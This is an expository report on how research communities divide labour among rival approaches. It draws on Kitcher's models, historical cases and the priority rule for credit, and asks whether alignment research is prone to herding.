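# Credit for being first as a safeguard against herding in research, and whether alignment research has one

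## Why a field can put too many people on its best idea

The division of cognitive labour is how the members of a research community are spread across rival approaches to the same problem, where an approach may be a method, a theory or a whole research programme. Philosophers and economists study it because even careful, well-informed researchers can nearly all end up working on the idea that looks best, leaving hardly anyone on the one that later turns out to be right. Several of them think science has a partial safeguard in the old custom of giving credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, may have only a weak form of that custom, and so may be more prone to this crowding than other fields.

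Much of the modern discussion starts from a story about chemists that Kitcher (1990) made up in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* to illustrate the problem. In the early 1770s almost every chemist in Europe held that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. Thirty years later, Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry, in which burning bodies take up oxygen, had replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence supports phlogiston to degree 0.51 and the new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the two figures. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches to the new chemistry as soon as the news spreads.

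No individual chemist in the story has made a mistake, yet the whole community has committed to one theory and then to the other, each time on a margin of two percentage points. Kitcher imagines a "philosopher-monarch" who could assign chemists to theories and wanted only that the community should reach the truth in the end. This ruler would keep some chemists on each theory.

In *Research motivations and the division of cognitive labor*, a student posting on the discussion site LessWrong objects that at 0.51 to 0.49 a rational chemist would not pick a side. She would suspend judgement, as one would in a close election with half the votes uncounted, and a community of such chemists would explore both theories. This seems right, or nearly so, for those numbers. But suspending judgement does not tell anyone which experiments to run, and if all the chemists break the tie by looking at the slightly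 higher figure, they will all end up working on the same theory. The objection also weakens as the gap widens, as the student partly concedes, and a community may want someone working on a theory that has fallen well behind.

The real chemists did not behave like the invented ones either. Chang (2010), in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, found that the shift to Lavoisier's system was slower and much less unanimous than even many historians have assumed. His table lists 24 dissenters. Eleven were die-hards, including Joseph Priestley and James Watt; eight were fence-sitters, including Henry Cavendish; and five, including Humphry Davy, turned against Lavoisier's system after it had become established. The list is a little generous, since three of the 24 died before Lavoisier published his textbook in 1789, but the pattern holds without them. Chang's explanation is that Lavoisier's arguments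 were excellent but not decisive, so some chemists changed their minds and others reasonably did not. Cavendish wrote in 1784 that experiment would hardly settle which view was truer, and he kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well.

When researchers in a field weigh the evidence differently, they spread out somewhat across theories even without an incentive to do so. That should lower one's confidence that herding is the normal state of science. It does not remove Kitcher's problem, because nothing ensures that disagreement produces the right spread. He also thinks a community is sometimes better off with a minority working on a theory that everyone, including that minority, could reasonably consider inferior.

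Continental drift is his example. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents move over geological time. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists produced apparently rigorous demonstrations that the forces required would be impossibly large, and most geologists dropped the idea. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, continued to defend it and made the case at length in *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. The geological establishment rejected the book quite severely, above all in North America, as Master recounts in *The reception of "Our Wandering Continents" (1937)*. Twelve years later du Toit's biographer thought the theory had probably passed its peak. Geologists now accept plate tectonics, in which the continents do move.

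Kitcher argues that if the geophysical arguments really did make drift implausible, then du Toit was irrational, but geology was still better off than if he had given up too. If instead a reasonable geologist could have gone either way, Kitcher concludes that far too few went du Toit's way.

Continental drift is an imperfect example, though. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, point out that plate tectonics is quite different from Wegener's original theory, so the holdouts were partly right at best. People also remember du Toit because drift was revived, and they don't cite the geologists who spent their careers on ideas that never were. Priestley helps correct for this, because his phlogiston theory lost for good and Kitcher still counts it "no bad thing" that Priestley and a few others gave it every last chance. Whether it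 is worth keeping a few people on an unpopular theory depends on what is known when they make that choice. It also depends on what the field gives up, since every chemist working on phlogiston is not working on oxygen.

### Believing an approach and working on it

A scientist can pursue a theory, spending research time extending it, applying it and trying to resolve its difficulties, without believing it is true. Kitcher takes this distinction between pursuit and belief from the philosopher Larry Laudan. In 1787, for example, every chemist could have believed Lavoisier while a third of them went on working with phlogiston. The distinction matters because a community that wants to hedge needs people working on different theories, and differences of opinion alone don't produce experiments.

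Everyone could believe the better theory while some people work on the other, but Kitcher thinks those people need a reason to work on a theory they believe is false. A researcher who wants to end up with true beliefs herself seems to have no such reason, since developing a doctrine that is probably false will probably yield more falsehood. Her choice begins to look rational only if her aim is for the community to reach true beliefs. Kitcher calls the first aim a personal epistemic intention ("epistemic" meaning to do with knowledge) and the second an impersonal one. He calls researchers who will take on the worse theory for the sake of the second aim "altruistically rational", and he admits that this is an even more bloodless ideal of the scientist than the one historians and sociologists already complain about.

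The weakest step in the argument is the claim that falsehood leads to more falsehood. A determined attempt to save the phlogiston theory can still produce knowledge by showing that the theory can't be saved. The LessWrong post makes the related point that someone who cares only about truth might choose a neglected area because more remains to be discovered there. That would give truth-seekers a motive to spread out even if they weren't thinking about the community or a prize. Kitcher's model doesn't include this motive, and how strong it is in practice is a separate question.

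A commenter under the same post raised a different doubt. Chemists on both sides knew about the rival theory, the commenter argued, and would have designed their experiments to tell the two apart, so researching phlogiston looked much like researching oxygen. If so, it hardly matters which theory each chemist believed or pursued. The post's author replied that a geologist testing whether volcanoes killed the dinosaurs digs mostly at different sites from one testing whether a meteorite did. The division of labour therefore matters when rival approaches require different work, and it matters more the longer people have to do that work before anyone can tell who was right.

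### Two ways to herd

The best split of researchers among approaches is the one that gives the community its highest chance of solving the problem. Herding means that one approach has more researchers than it would have under that split. A large number of researchers on one approach is therefore not enough to show herding. The number may be right if the approach is far more promising than the rest or needs many people before it yields anything.

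Researchers can herd by copying one another. Suppose a student has read about two approaches and slightly prefers the less popular one. She sees that five people she respects have chosen the other, supposes they know something she doesn't, and joins them. The next student sees six people on the popular approach. Economists call this an information cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which someone who observes others makes the same choice whatever her own private information suggests. Because the later choices don't depend on private information, they add no evidence about which approach is better. Six people on an approach look like six independent judgements when there may have been only one or two. Concern for reputation can also lead people to herd, and *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital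 Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) covers it alongside cascades in a review of why investors and analysts move together.

Researchers can also herd without looking at each other's choices. Kitcher illustrates this with a second fable, which clearly recalls the search for the structure of DNA. A community of chemists wants to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can take X-ray photographs and reason from those, or they can guess and build toy models. They all agree that a person working alone has a better chance with the X-rays, so each of them independently uses X-rays. In the fable only the models would have worked, so the chemists, Kitcher writes, "are still working on the problem".

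Telling these chemists how many colleagues are already on each method may not help. Suppose forty people using X-rays have a 60 per cent chance of success, and one more would raise it to 60.1 per cent. Three people building models have a 10 per cent chance, and one more would raise it to 13 per cent. A chemist who wants to be on the method that finds the answer will still join the forty, because 60.1 is more than 13, even though she would help the community far more by working on the models.

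The two causes need different remedies. Cascades could not start if students had to commit before learning what others had chosen, but the X-ray chemists would stay where they are. To move them, an approach has to become less attractive to each individual as more people join it.

### Credit for being first

Competition for credit might keep researchers from crowding onto one idea. Credit is recognition by other researchers, and the jobs, grants and prizes it brings. The priority rule is the custom that whoever makes a discovery first gets all or most of the credit for it. In the classic study, *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the Columbia sociologist Robert Merton collected disputes over who had been first and asked why scientists have them so often.

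Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz fought for years over credit for the calculus. Newton, as president of the Royal Society, packed the committee that was to judge the matter and anonymously wrote the preface to one of its reports. In another of Merton's cases, Cavendish, Watt and Lavoisier, or their supporters, argued over which of the three had first shown that water is a compound, even though Cavendish was famously shy and cared little for public notice.

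Cases like his are Merton's evidence that vanity doesn't explain fights over priority. Some scientists are surely vain, but modest ones got drawn in too, and friends and bystanders with nothing to gain often fought hardest. Merton's explanation was that scientists are expected above all to be original, and a scientist can learn that she has been original only from the recognition of her peers. Recognition is also about the only property she has in her work, since anyone may use a result once she publishes it. Someone who takes the credit therefore takes nearly everything, and onlookers react as people do to a broken rule. Garfield, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, summarizes Merton's paper as showing that recognition by peers is central to the reward system of science.

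Kitcher added to this account the idea that the custom might serve to spread researchers out. He asked whether chemists eager for a prize might divide their labour better than high-minded ones. The philosopher Michael Strevens developed this idea into an argument that the priority rule produces something close to the best distribution of researchers. He later examined how the rule can fall short of this in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). Kitcher was wary from the start. The institutions of science grew out of proposals by people with quite different purposes, and he thought it would be very surprising if an analysis of the best arrangement simply vindicated those institutions.

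### Why alignment research might be different

Alignment research has several rival approaches and no agreement on which will work, so how to divide researchers among them is an open question. The field also developed partly outside the journals and conferences that other fields use to give credit. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where many alignment researchers post and discuss their work, officially opened in October 2018, after a trial version that July. In a statement reproduced on the EA Forum, its founders said they might once have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but expected an online forum to give faster and more thorough review.

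*An alignment journal features and policies*, written by people planning a peer-reviewed journal, describes a field whose informally reviewed work appears as preprints, company and institute reports, and forum posts. A few pieces get deep scrutiny, but most get little from experts, who generally go unrewarded for their time. Workshop papers do not count as formal publications for career purposes. The planners are promoting a journal, so they naturally emphasize the gaps. If they are broadly right, though, much credit in alignment research is diffuse, meaning people give it informally or spread it over a group, and being first brings an individual little extra.

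Alignment researchers' motives may differ too. The AI Alignment Forum's founders gave as their first priority "to avert catastrophic outcomes from unaligned Artificial Intelligence", according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. That is mission motivation, wanting the problem solved more than wanting recognition for solving it. A founding statement is weak evidence of what motivates several hundred other people, but if the motive is common, it could either reduce herding or increase it. Researchers with this motive might be like the altruistically rational scientists in Kitcher's footnote, content to take a neglected approach because somebody should. Or they might each conclude, like the X-ray chemists, that a problem this serious calls for working on whatever looks most likely to succeed. The forum could also add a cascade, because everyone on it can see what the most respected researchers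 favour.

To judge which of these is closer to the truth, we first need to know the best split of researchers among ideas, since without it we can't tell whether too many are working on one. The report then covers the split that competition for credit produces, the assumptions behind that result, and the size of the reward for being first in fields where researchers have measured it. These findings provide a baseline for examining how alignment researchers earn credit, whether a sense of mission can serve the same purpose, and whether too many of them are in fact working on the same ideas.

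## Working out the best split between rival approaches

The fable of the X-ray chemists becomes a calculation once each approach has a return function, which gives its chance of success for any number of people working on it. Kitcher asks how a ruler should divide N equally able researchers between two approaches. The ruler puts n of them on approach A and the other N − n on approach B, and wants the n that makes it most likely that somebody finds a right answer. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a right answer.

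Officials have occasionally held this role. In 1879, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce worked on a similar problem to advise the superintendent of the United States Coast Survey, who had to divide resources among scientists. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) traces Kitcher's method back to Peirce.

Kitcher requires a return function to be zero when nobody works on the approach, to rise as people join, and to level off at p, the chance of success the approach would have with unlimited labour. The second condition can fail. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out to Kitcher that if a method involves watching an easily disturbed animal, a crowd of observers may spoil the work for everybody.

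The simpler of Kitcher's two return functions is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where e is the base of natural logarithms and k sets how quickly the approach responds to extra people. If k is 0.2, each new researcher closes about 18 per cent of whatever gap remains between the present chance and the ceiling. The first person therefore adds the most, and everyone after that adds less than the person before. The amount that one more researcher adds is her marginal contribution.

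Kitcher also assumes, to keep the algebra short, that A and B never both succeed. The community's chance is then just the sum of the two:

p1(1 − e^(−kn)) + p2(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

At the best split, moving a researcher in either direction gains nothing, so the marginal contributions on A and B must be equal. The slope of A's return function is k·p1·e^(−kn), and the slope of B's is k·p2·e^(−k(N − n)). Setting them equal, cancelling k and taking natural logarithms gives ln p1 − kn = ln p2 − k(N − n), and therefore

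n = (kN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2k

If the two ceilings are equal, the logarithms cancel and half the researchers go to each approach. If A has the higher ceiling, A gets only a few extra people, because the split depends on the ceilings only through their logarithms. With k at 0.2, doubling the ratio of A's ceiling to B's moves fewer than two people from B to A, however large the community is.

The ruler should divide her researchers whenever this formula puts n below N, which happens when

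ln p1 − ln p2 < kN

A research community should divide its people between the approaches if it is large, if the approaches respond quickly to extra people, or if their ceilings are close together. A small community should put everyone on the better approach if both respond slowly and their ceilings are very different.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 20 researchers, k is 0.2, approach A has a ceiling of 0.5 and approach B has a ceiling of 0.3. The formula gives n = 11.3, so the best whole-number split is 11 researchers on A and 9 on B.

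| On A | On B | A's chance | B's chance | Chance of an answer if both cannot succeed | Chance of an answer if successes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.491 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.475 | 0.190 | 0.665 | 0.575 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.455 | 0.239 | 0.694 | 0.585 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 0.695 | 0.584 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.432 | 0.259 | 0.692 | 0.580 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.316 | 0.285 | 0.601 | 0.511 |
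| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

With everyone on A, the community has a 0.491 chance of an answer. The twentieth person on A adds only 0.002 to that. As the first person on B, she would add 0.054, about 27 times as much, even though B is the worse approach. Moving nine people from A to B lowers A's chance of success by less than 0.05 and gives B a 0.25 chance, which brings the community's total to 0.695.

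Most of the gain comes from the first few people who move. Five researchers on B raise the community's chance to 0.665, and any split with between 9 and 14 people on A gives at least 0.679. A field can therefore miss the best split by several people and lose very little, but it loses a lot if it leaves a decent approach empty or nearly empty.

On the same figures, it is sometimes right to concentrate everyone on A. If the community had only three researchers, all three should work on A, and a fourth should go to B. With 20 researchers, the ruler should assign no one to B only if B's ceiling fell to about 0.01.

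Kitcher assumes that the two approaches never both succeed. This assumption suits theories that contradict each other but fits methods poorly, since X-ray photographs and toy models could both reveal the same structure. Kitcher calls the assumption "nontrivial" and reports that dropping it makes the algebra much longer but leads to qualitatively similar conclusions.

In the example he is right about the split, which hardly changes. If the two successes are independent, so that one doesn't affect the probability of the other, the community's chance of an answer is the sum of the separate chances minus their product. The best split becomes 12 people on A and 8 on B, with a 0.585 chance of an answer. The extra person goes to A because a success on B is now redundant whenever A also succeeds, and A succeeds more often than B.

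The benefit of dividing shrinks much more, from 20 percentage points when the approaches could not both succeed to 9 when they are independent. If the approaches tended to fail for the same reasons, B would usually be worth even less as a hedge. So how much a field loses by herding depends on how far its approaches overlap, and two approaches with different names may overlap a lot.

### Approaches that need a critical mass

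So far the first person on an approach has been the most useful one. Kitcher doubts that this is always realistic. An approach may need a critical mass, meaning that a few people get almost nowhere, progress speeds up once enough have joined, and it slows again as the approach fills up. His second return function has this S shape:

p(3n² − 2n³/kN) / k²N² for n up to kN, and p for any larger n

The letter k now means the share of the whole community that an approach needs to reach its ceiling, so an approach with a large k needs many people. Earlier, a large k meant that an approach responded quickly.

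If k is below 1/2, the community has enough researchers to bring both approaches to their ceilings, and it should do so. With 20 researchers and k at 0.4, each approach needs eight people. All splits that give each approach at least eight are equally good, and with the ceilings from the example, the community's chance of success is 0.8.

When k is between 1/2 and 1, the community can fill one approach but not both. Kitcher shows that the ruler should stop a little before A is full and send everyone else to B, because the last people on A add almost nothing while B is on the steep part of its curve. With k at 0.75, an approach needs 15 people to reach its ceiling. Putting 15 people on A and 5 on B gives a 0.578 chance of an answer. The best split, 12 on A and 8 on B, gives 0.613, although neither approach reaches its ceiling.

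Once k reaches 1, a single approach needs at least the whole community, and everyone should work on the better one. If each approach needs 30 people and there are still only 20, putting all of them on A gives a 0.370 chance of success. Splitting them 11 and 9, which was best in the first example, cuts the chance to 0.217 because neither group is large enough to get far.

A crowded field in this last position is not herding. The need for a critical mass also complicates the praise for stubborn minorities like du Toit's. When k is 0.75, a single researcher on B contributes a 0.004 chance of solving the problem, compared with 0.054 when returns diminish from the start. A lone researcher on such an approach is almost no help in solving the problem now, but she might keep the idea alive until others join, a benefit Kitcher's calculation leaves out.

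### Choosing between theories

Kitcher changes the calculation for theories, the subject of his opening story. The community is unsure whether a theory is true and, if it is, whether its supporters will manage to clear up its problems. The probabilities that the two theories are true, q1 and q2, add up to 1, and q1 is slightly larger.

Kitcher then considers the payoffs at what he calls "the time of reckoning". If everyone has worked on the true theory, the community gains an amount u1. If everyone has worked on the false one, it loses the same amount. If it has divided its labour, the dispute may be settled, which happens when one theory has overcome its problems and the other has had a fair chance to do so but failed. Settling the dispute is worth u2, which is positive but less than u1. If the dispute remains unsettled, the community neither gains nor loses.

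He makes the "very optimistic" assumption that only a true theory can overcome all its problems. He also uses the S-shaped return function and supposes that both theories can reach the same ceiling, p. Whichever theory is true then has a chance p of being vindicated, so dividing is worth p·u2 on average. Putting everyone on the leading theory is worth q1·u1 − q2·u1. Dividing is therefore better when

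p·u2 > (q1 − q2)·u1

The chemists' two probabilities, 0.51 and 0.49, differ by only 0.02. If settling the dispute by dividing is worth half as much as having had everyone on the true theory, dividing is the better choice as long as p, the probability that it settles the dispute, is above 0.04.

At 0.9 and 0.1 it could not win on those terms, because p would have to be 1.6. Even if u2 were almost as large as u1, p would have to be above 0.8. Kitcher works out this version only for theories that are nearly level, so it supports du Toit, whose theory had fallen well behind, less than it supports a divided chemistry in 1787. This version probably undervalues small minorities, though. The payoff u2 is the same whether the weaker theory has half the field or just enough people to give it a fair chance, so a modest hedge gives up as much as an even split.

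When the rivals are theories rather than methods, work on the losing side is also useful. A serious attempt to rescue phlogiston helps settle the dispute even when it fails, whereas in the example with 20 researchers, work on method B is useful only if B succeeds.

### Where the numbers could come from

Researchers in a real field have to estimate p and k, and Kitcher suggests that they could get some of the values from track records. If chemists have used X-rays and model-building on many molecules, with similar numbers of people on each, and X-rays have worked much more often, then X-rays should get the higher return function for the next molecule. He otherwise leaves open what the probabilities mean and thinks any of the usual interpretations would do.

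Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) disagree in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They argue that any probability between 0 and 1 in a return function must be subjective, a bet that the community is willing to make. It can't be a frequency, because a research project is new and people carry it out only once. It can't be an intrinsic chance either, because in their view that chance is always 0 or 1. Phlogiston chemistry rested on a false assumption, so its chance of uncovering the principles of chemical reactions was always 0. The researchers who thought that DNA carries heredity were right, so their chance was 1, whatever their colleagues believed.

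Kitcher's formula still works even though a theory is true or false regardless of what anyone bets on it. The term p can be read as someone's confidence that the approach is sound, and 1 − e^(−kn) as the chance that n people finish the work in time if it is. Multiplying the two gives the same return function as before. Whether they finish in time may also be settled in advance, but so is the fall of a coin, and people still find it useful to give heads a probability of one half.

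Decision theorists are used to planning with subjective probabilities. Suppes (1982), in *Rational allocation of resources to scientific research*, treats research funding as a choice of this kind. The best split then depends on what someone believes at the time, so putting 11 of 20 people on A was not necessarily a mistake even if B later turns out to be the sound approach.

Two informed people can therefore disagree about whether a field is herding. Muldoon and Weisberg expect such disagreement to be normal. They argue that past successes and failures might persuade everyone that A is more promising than B, while people's estimates of how promising each one is still differ. They also simulated researchers who act on differing estimates, which bears on whether individuals can find the best split for themselves.

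Disagreement about ceilings matters fairly little to the ruler. Suppose a sceptic gives approach B a ceiling of 0.1 instead of 0.3. By her figures, the best split is 14 and 6, which gives a 0.539 chance of an answer, while the original split of 11 and 9 gives 0.528. If she is right, overestimating B's ceiling by a factor of three lowers the chance of an answer by about one percentage point.

Disagreement about k can matter much more. If k in the first return function were 0.02 instead of 0.2, all 20 researchers should work on A. The answer can also reverse if the approaches need a critical mass of researchers. Unfortunately, people seem least able to measure these two things.

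Vaccine development shows how far one can get with ceilings alone. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, worked out which COVID-19 vaccine candidates a government should back before trials had finished. They set the probabilities from historical data and conversations with experts. In their August 2020 figures, a candidate succeeded only if nothing went wrong at any of four levels:

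- There was a 0.9 chance that a vaccine was feasible at all.
- The candidate's general technology, or platform, had a 0.8 chance if it was well established, 0.6 if it used RNA and 0.4 if it used DNA.
- The candidate's subtype within that platform had a 0.8 chance.
- The candidate itself had a 0.5 chance if it was already in the last phase of trials, and less if it was not.

Multiplying these gives an RNA vaccine in late trials about a 0.22 chance of success, and one on an established platform about 0.29. Because candidates on the same platform can fail for some of the same reasons, backing a candidate on a second platform protects a buyer better than backing another on the first. The best portfolio for the United States contained 27 candidates.

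By January 2021 the estimates looked somewhat pessimistic. The economists had expected several failures, but only one vaccine with substantial investment behind it had definitely failed, and the RNA vaccines had worked. Ahuja and colleagues could not tell from one pandemic whether the world had been lucky or they had misjudged the chances of success or the correlation between them. However, a higher estimate would not have changed the portfolio much. Raising the RNA platform's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered the best number of candidates for the United States only from 27 to 24.

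These governments were buying factory capacity for existing candidates, and the calculation assumed that a candidate's chance of success did not depend on how much they bought. The calculation can therefore help with setting p but not k. The same seems true of the 16 vaccine platform projects that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, a non-profit funder, considered for about 140 million dollars. In *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, Gouglas and Marsh describe how experts supplied a probability of success for each project.

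Energy research comes closer to a full return function, because analysts there have asked specialists how a technology would turn out at different levels of research funding. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (2016) uses expert judgements to estimate that public money brings the greatest returns in energy storage and solar panels, and reports that the actual allocation of funds was very different from the best portfolios. A claim of herding requires this kind of comparison between actual and best allocations, although this one covers money rather than researchers and is only as good as the experts' judgement.

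*Too Early to Pick Winners* (Anadon, Baker and colleagues, 2016) argues that disagreement among energy experts is itself a reason to diversify. A simple case shows why it might be. Say one expert gives A a ceiling of 0.6 and B a ceiling of 0.2, and an equally credible expert gives the reverse. A planner who averages their estimates gets 0.4 for each and should split her researchers evenly, though neither expert would.

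All of these calculations start from a fixed list of approaches. *A Unified Model of the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2014) objects that new theories have to come from the same labour that develops the old ones, so a community that assigns everyone to existing theories will never produce a new one. In a young field, the best split may therefore need a third group that works on neither A nor B, and Kitcher's formula cannot be used to calculate how large that group should be.

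## Working out the split that credit for priority produces

In most fields researchers choose their own approaches, and Kitcher's high-minded chemists all chose the X-rays. Kitcher therefore imagines a neighbouring nation whose chemists are "ruthless egoists". They want the prize for discovering the molecule's structure and don't care which method reveals it, so each picks the method that gives her the best chance of winning.

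### Kitcher's prize lottery

Kitcher assumes that if an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win the prize. Joining an approach is then like buying a ticket in a lottery that may or may not pay out. If a(n) is approach A's chance of success with n people on it, each of those people wins with probability

a(n)/n

Another person makes the approach more likely to succeed. But when returns diminish from the start, the chance of success grows more slowly than the number of people sharing it, so each newcomer lowers everyone else's expected credit. This gives the egoists a reason to leave a crowded approach, which the X-ray chemists never had. If b(m) is approach B's chance of success with m people on it, a researcher on A should switch to B when

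b(m + 1)/(m + 1) > a(n)/n

The left side has m + 1 because she would be one of the people sharing B's prize.

Kitcher says Ronald Fisher's account of the sex ratio heavily influenced his thinking here. Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, argued that when one sex is rare, its members have a better chance of mating, so parents who produce that sex have more grandchildren and the shortage corrects itself. Similarly, an uncrowded approach attracts researchers who want the prize.

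The table applies the lottery to the earlier example of 20 researchers, with ceilings of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. Each figure is one person's chance of winning the prize.

| On A | On B | Each person on A | The same person if she moved to B | Each person on B | The same person if she moved to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.0245 | 0.0544 | – | – |
| 15 | 5 | 0.0317 | 0.0349 | 0.0379 | 0.0300 |
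| 14 | 6 | 0.0335 | 0.0323 | 0.0349 | 0.0317 |
| 13 | 7 | 0.0356 | 0.0299 | 0.0323 | 0.0335 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.0404 | 0.0259 | 0.0278 | 0.0379 |

When everyone is on A, the first person to leave more than doubles her chance of winning. Others follow her until there are 14 people on A and 6 on B, at which point nobody would gain by switching. Kitcher calls such a distribution stable. This split is also attainable in his sense, meaning that the community reaches it from any starting point as people switch one at a time.

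The split that credit for priority produces gives the community a 0.679 chance of an answer. The ruler's best split, 11 and 9, gives 0.695, and having everyone work on A gives 0.491. The egoists therefore get about nine tenths of the benefit of dividing the work, without anyone organising them.

Kitcher also has a rough formula for the number of people on A at the stable split:

p1N/(p1 + p2)

This divides the researchers in proportion to the two ceilings, p1 and p2. It works when k is large enough for both groups to come close to their ceilings, because each person's credit is then about p1/n on A and p2/(N − n) on B. More exactly, e^(−kp2N/(p1 + p2)) has to be far below 1. In the example it is only down to 0.22, so the formula gives 12.5 people on A when the true balance point is about 13.7.

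The result also requires that B's ceiling not be too small, so competition for a prize protects a close rival much better than a long shot. A person alone on B wins with a probability of only 0.18 times B's ceiling. Nobody will leave A for that unless the ceiling is above about 0.135, whereas the ruler would send someone to B at any ceiling above about 0.01. If B's ceiling is 0.1, the best split is 14 people on A and 6 on B, which gives a 0.539 chance of an answer, but the lottery leaves B empty and the chance is only 0.491.

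### Why too many people stay on the better approach

Under the lottery, 14 people work on A instead of the ruler's 11, because each person's expected credit equals the group's average contribution. The ruler assigns people by marginal contribution, which is lower than the average whenever returns diminish.

The 14th person on A raises its chance of success by only 0.007. Yet her chance of winning the prize is 0.0335, about five times as much, because she is as likely to win as any of the other 13. Most of the credit she expects to win would have gone to one of them without her. If she moved to B, she would raise its chance of success by 0.016, and the community would be almost one percentage point better off. But her own chance of winning would drop slightly, to 0.0323, so she stays.

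Fishing boats crowd a rich fishing ground for the same reason. A new boat catches about as much as each of the others, but most of its catch is fish they would have caught anyway.

The gap between average and marginal contribution widens as more researchers join an approach, so the better approach ends up overcrowded. If both approaches had the same ceiling, the lottery would split the community in half, as the ruler would.

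### Communities that get stuck

The lottery can fail badly when approaches need a critical mass. In the earlier example of Kitcher's S-shaped return function, each approach needs 8 of the 20 researchers to reach its ceiling, and the ruler can get a 0.8 chance of an answer by putting at least 8 on each. But if all 20 start on A, each has a 0.025 chance of the prize. Someone who left for B would have only a 0.013 chance, because one person can do little there alone. So nobody leaves, and the community's chance of an answer stays at 0.5.

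A split of 13 and 7 would also be stable, and it would give a 0.787 chance of finding an answer. But researchers who start in the herd cannot reach that split by moving one at a time.

Kitcher's remedy is for several people to switch approaches together. This can happen in laboratories, where graduate students have to follow when the head changes approach. In the example, two people who switch together still lose a little, with a 0.023 chance each, but three people gain, with a 0.032 chance each. A fourth person then does better by joining them, then a fifth, and people stop switching when the split reaches 13 and 7. Kitcher concludes that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can make a community more flexible.

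Kitcher blames the trap on communities that are too big, which is a little misleading. In his formula, k is a share of the community, so each approach needs more people in a larger community. With k at 0.4, a researcher who switches from A to B alone gains slightly in a community of nine but loses in a community of ten. If each approach instead needed eight people whatever the size of the field, growth would help, because from 39 researchers upwards so many people share the prize on A that even one person who switches alone does better on B. The trap comes from kN, the number of people a new approach needs before it makes real progress, and Kitcher's own more exact statement is about that number.

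For rival theories, he changes the prize to being remembered as an early champion of the theory that everyone eventually accepts. If the community is already divided, the share of scientists working on each theory settles at that theory's probability of being true. The chemists of 1787 would end up with 51 per cent on one theory and 49 per cent on the other. That is one of the best splits, as long as 49 per cent of the field is enough to give a theory a full trial. With this prize too, a community that starts out united can get stuck on one theory.

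Motives other than ambition might also keep people on the less popular side. Kitcher mentions perseverance, personal investment and national loyalty, but he does not model them.

### Paying only the first to finish

Kitcher describes a prize for whoever makes the discovery, but he does not explicitly discuss the priority rule, as Strevens points out in his later paper on herding. Strevens examines the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to allocate resources among approaches, and asks why science uses one that rewards runners-up so little.

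Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, quote Strevens's two-part definition of the priority rule. Rewards depend on achievement, not effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement. A team that works as hard as the winners but finishes a week later therefore gets nothing. Strevens argues that the rule is a good way to distribute researchers across projects, even though it seems a poor way to encourage hard work.

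He compares it with other schemes. Under the one he calls Marge, as Muldoon and Weisberg describe it, the community rewards researchers according to how much they raise their approach's chance of success. Under Goal, it rewards only researchers whose approach succeeds, whether or not another succeeded earlier. Under Priority, it rewards only researchers on the approach that succeeds first.

If Goal rewards people in proportion to what they added, it has the same effect as Marge on someone who cares about her average reward. Suppose a researcher adds 0.01 to an approach's chance of success. Marge gives her a hundredth of the prize for certain, and Goal gives her the whole prize in the one case in a hundred where her work makes the difference, so her average reward is the same. Both schemes therefore equalise marginal contributions across the two approaches, as Kitcher's ruler does when the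 approaches cannot both succeed.

The argument for Priority starts from the case where both approaches can succeed but the second success adds nothing. Suppose A and B succeed independently, with probabilities a and b. An extra researcher on A then helps only if B fails, so her value to the community is her marginal contribution to A multiplied by (1 − b). The value of an extra researcher on B is her marginal contribution to B multiplied by (1 − a), which is a bigger reduction because A is the stronger approach. Marge rewards marginal contributions without these reductions, so it puts too many people on B.

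Priority rewards redundant work only some of the time. If both approaches succeed and each is equally likely to have finished first, A's researchers get the credit in half of those cases. Someone on A therefore expects credit equal to her marginal contribution multiplied by (1 − b/2), and someone on B expects hers multiplied by (1 − a/2). With 12 people on A and 8 on B, redundancy lowers the value of work on A by 24 per cent and on B by 45 per cent. Priority lowers expected credit by 12 per cent on A and 23 per cent on B, which is half the correction the ruler would make.

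Romero's *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) explains the effect without algebra. Scientists spread out across approaches whether the community rewards each approach according to its expected value or rewards only the winner. But more of them join the stronger approach when only the winner is rewarded, because succeeding first matters.

The effect is easiest to see if fractions of a researcher are allowed. With independent successes, the best split of the 20 researchers has about 12.1 on A. Under Marge, 11.3 work on A, and under Priority 11.6 do, which is closer to the best split but still slightly too few.

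Priority does better if the stronger approach is also usually the faster one. In the example, it gives exactly the best split if A would finish first in about 73 per cent of the cases where both succeed. If A would always finish first, 12.8 people join it, which is slightly too many. Rubin and Schneider quote Strevens as calling the rule "well-attuned" to differences in speed between approaches and to how far their successes are correlated. Here the rule adjusts in the right direction, but it isn't guaranteed to adjust by the right amount.

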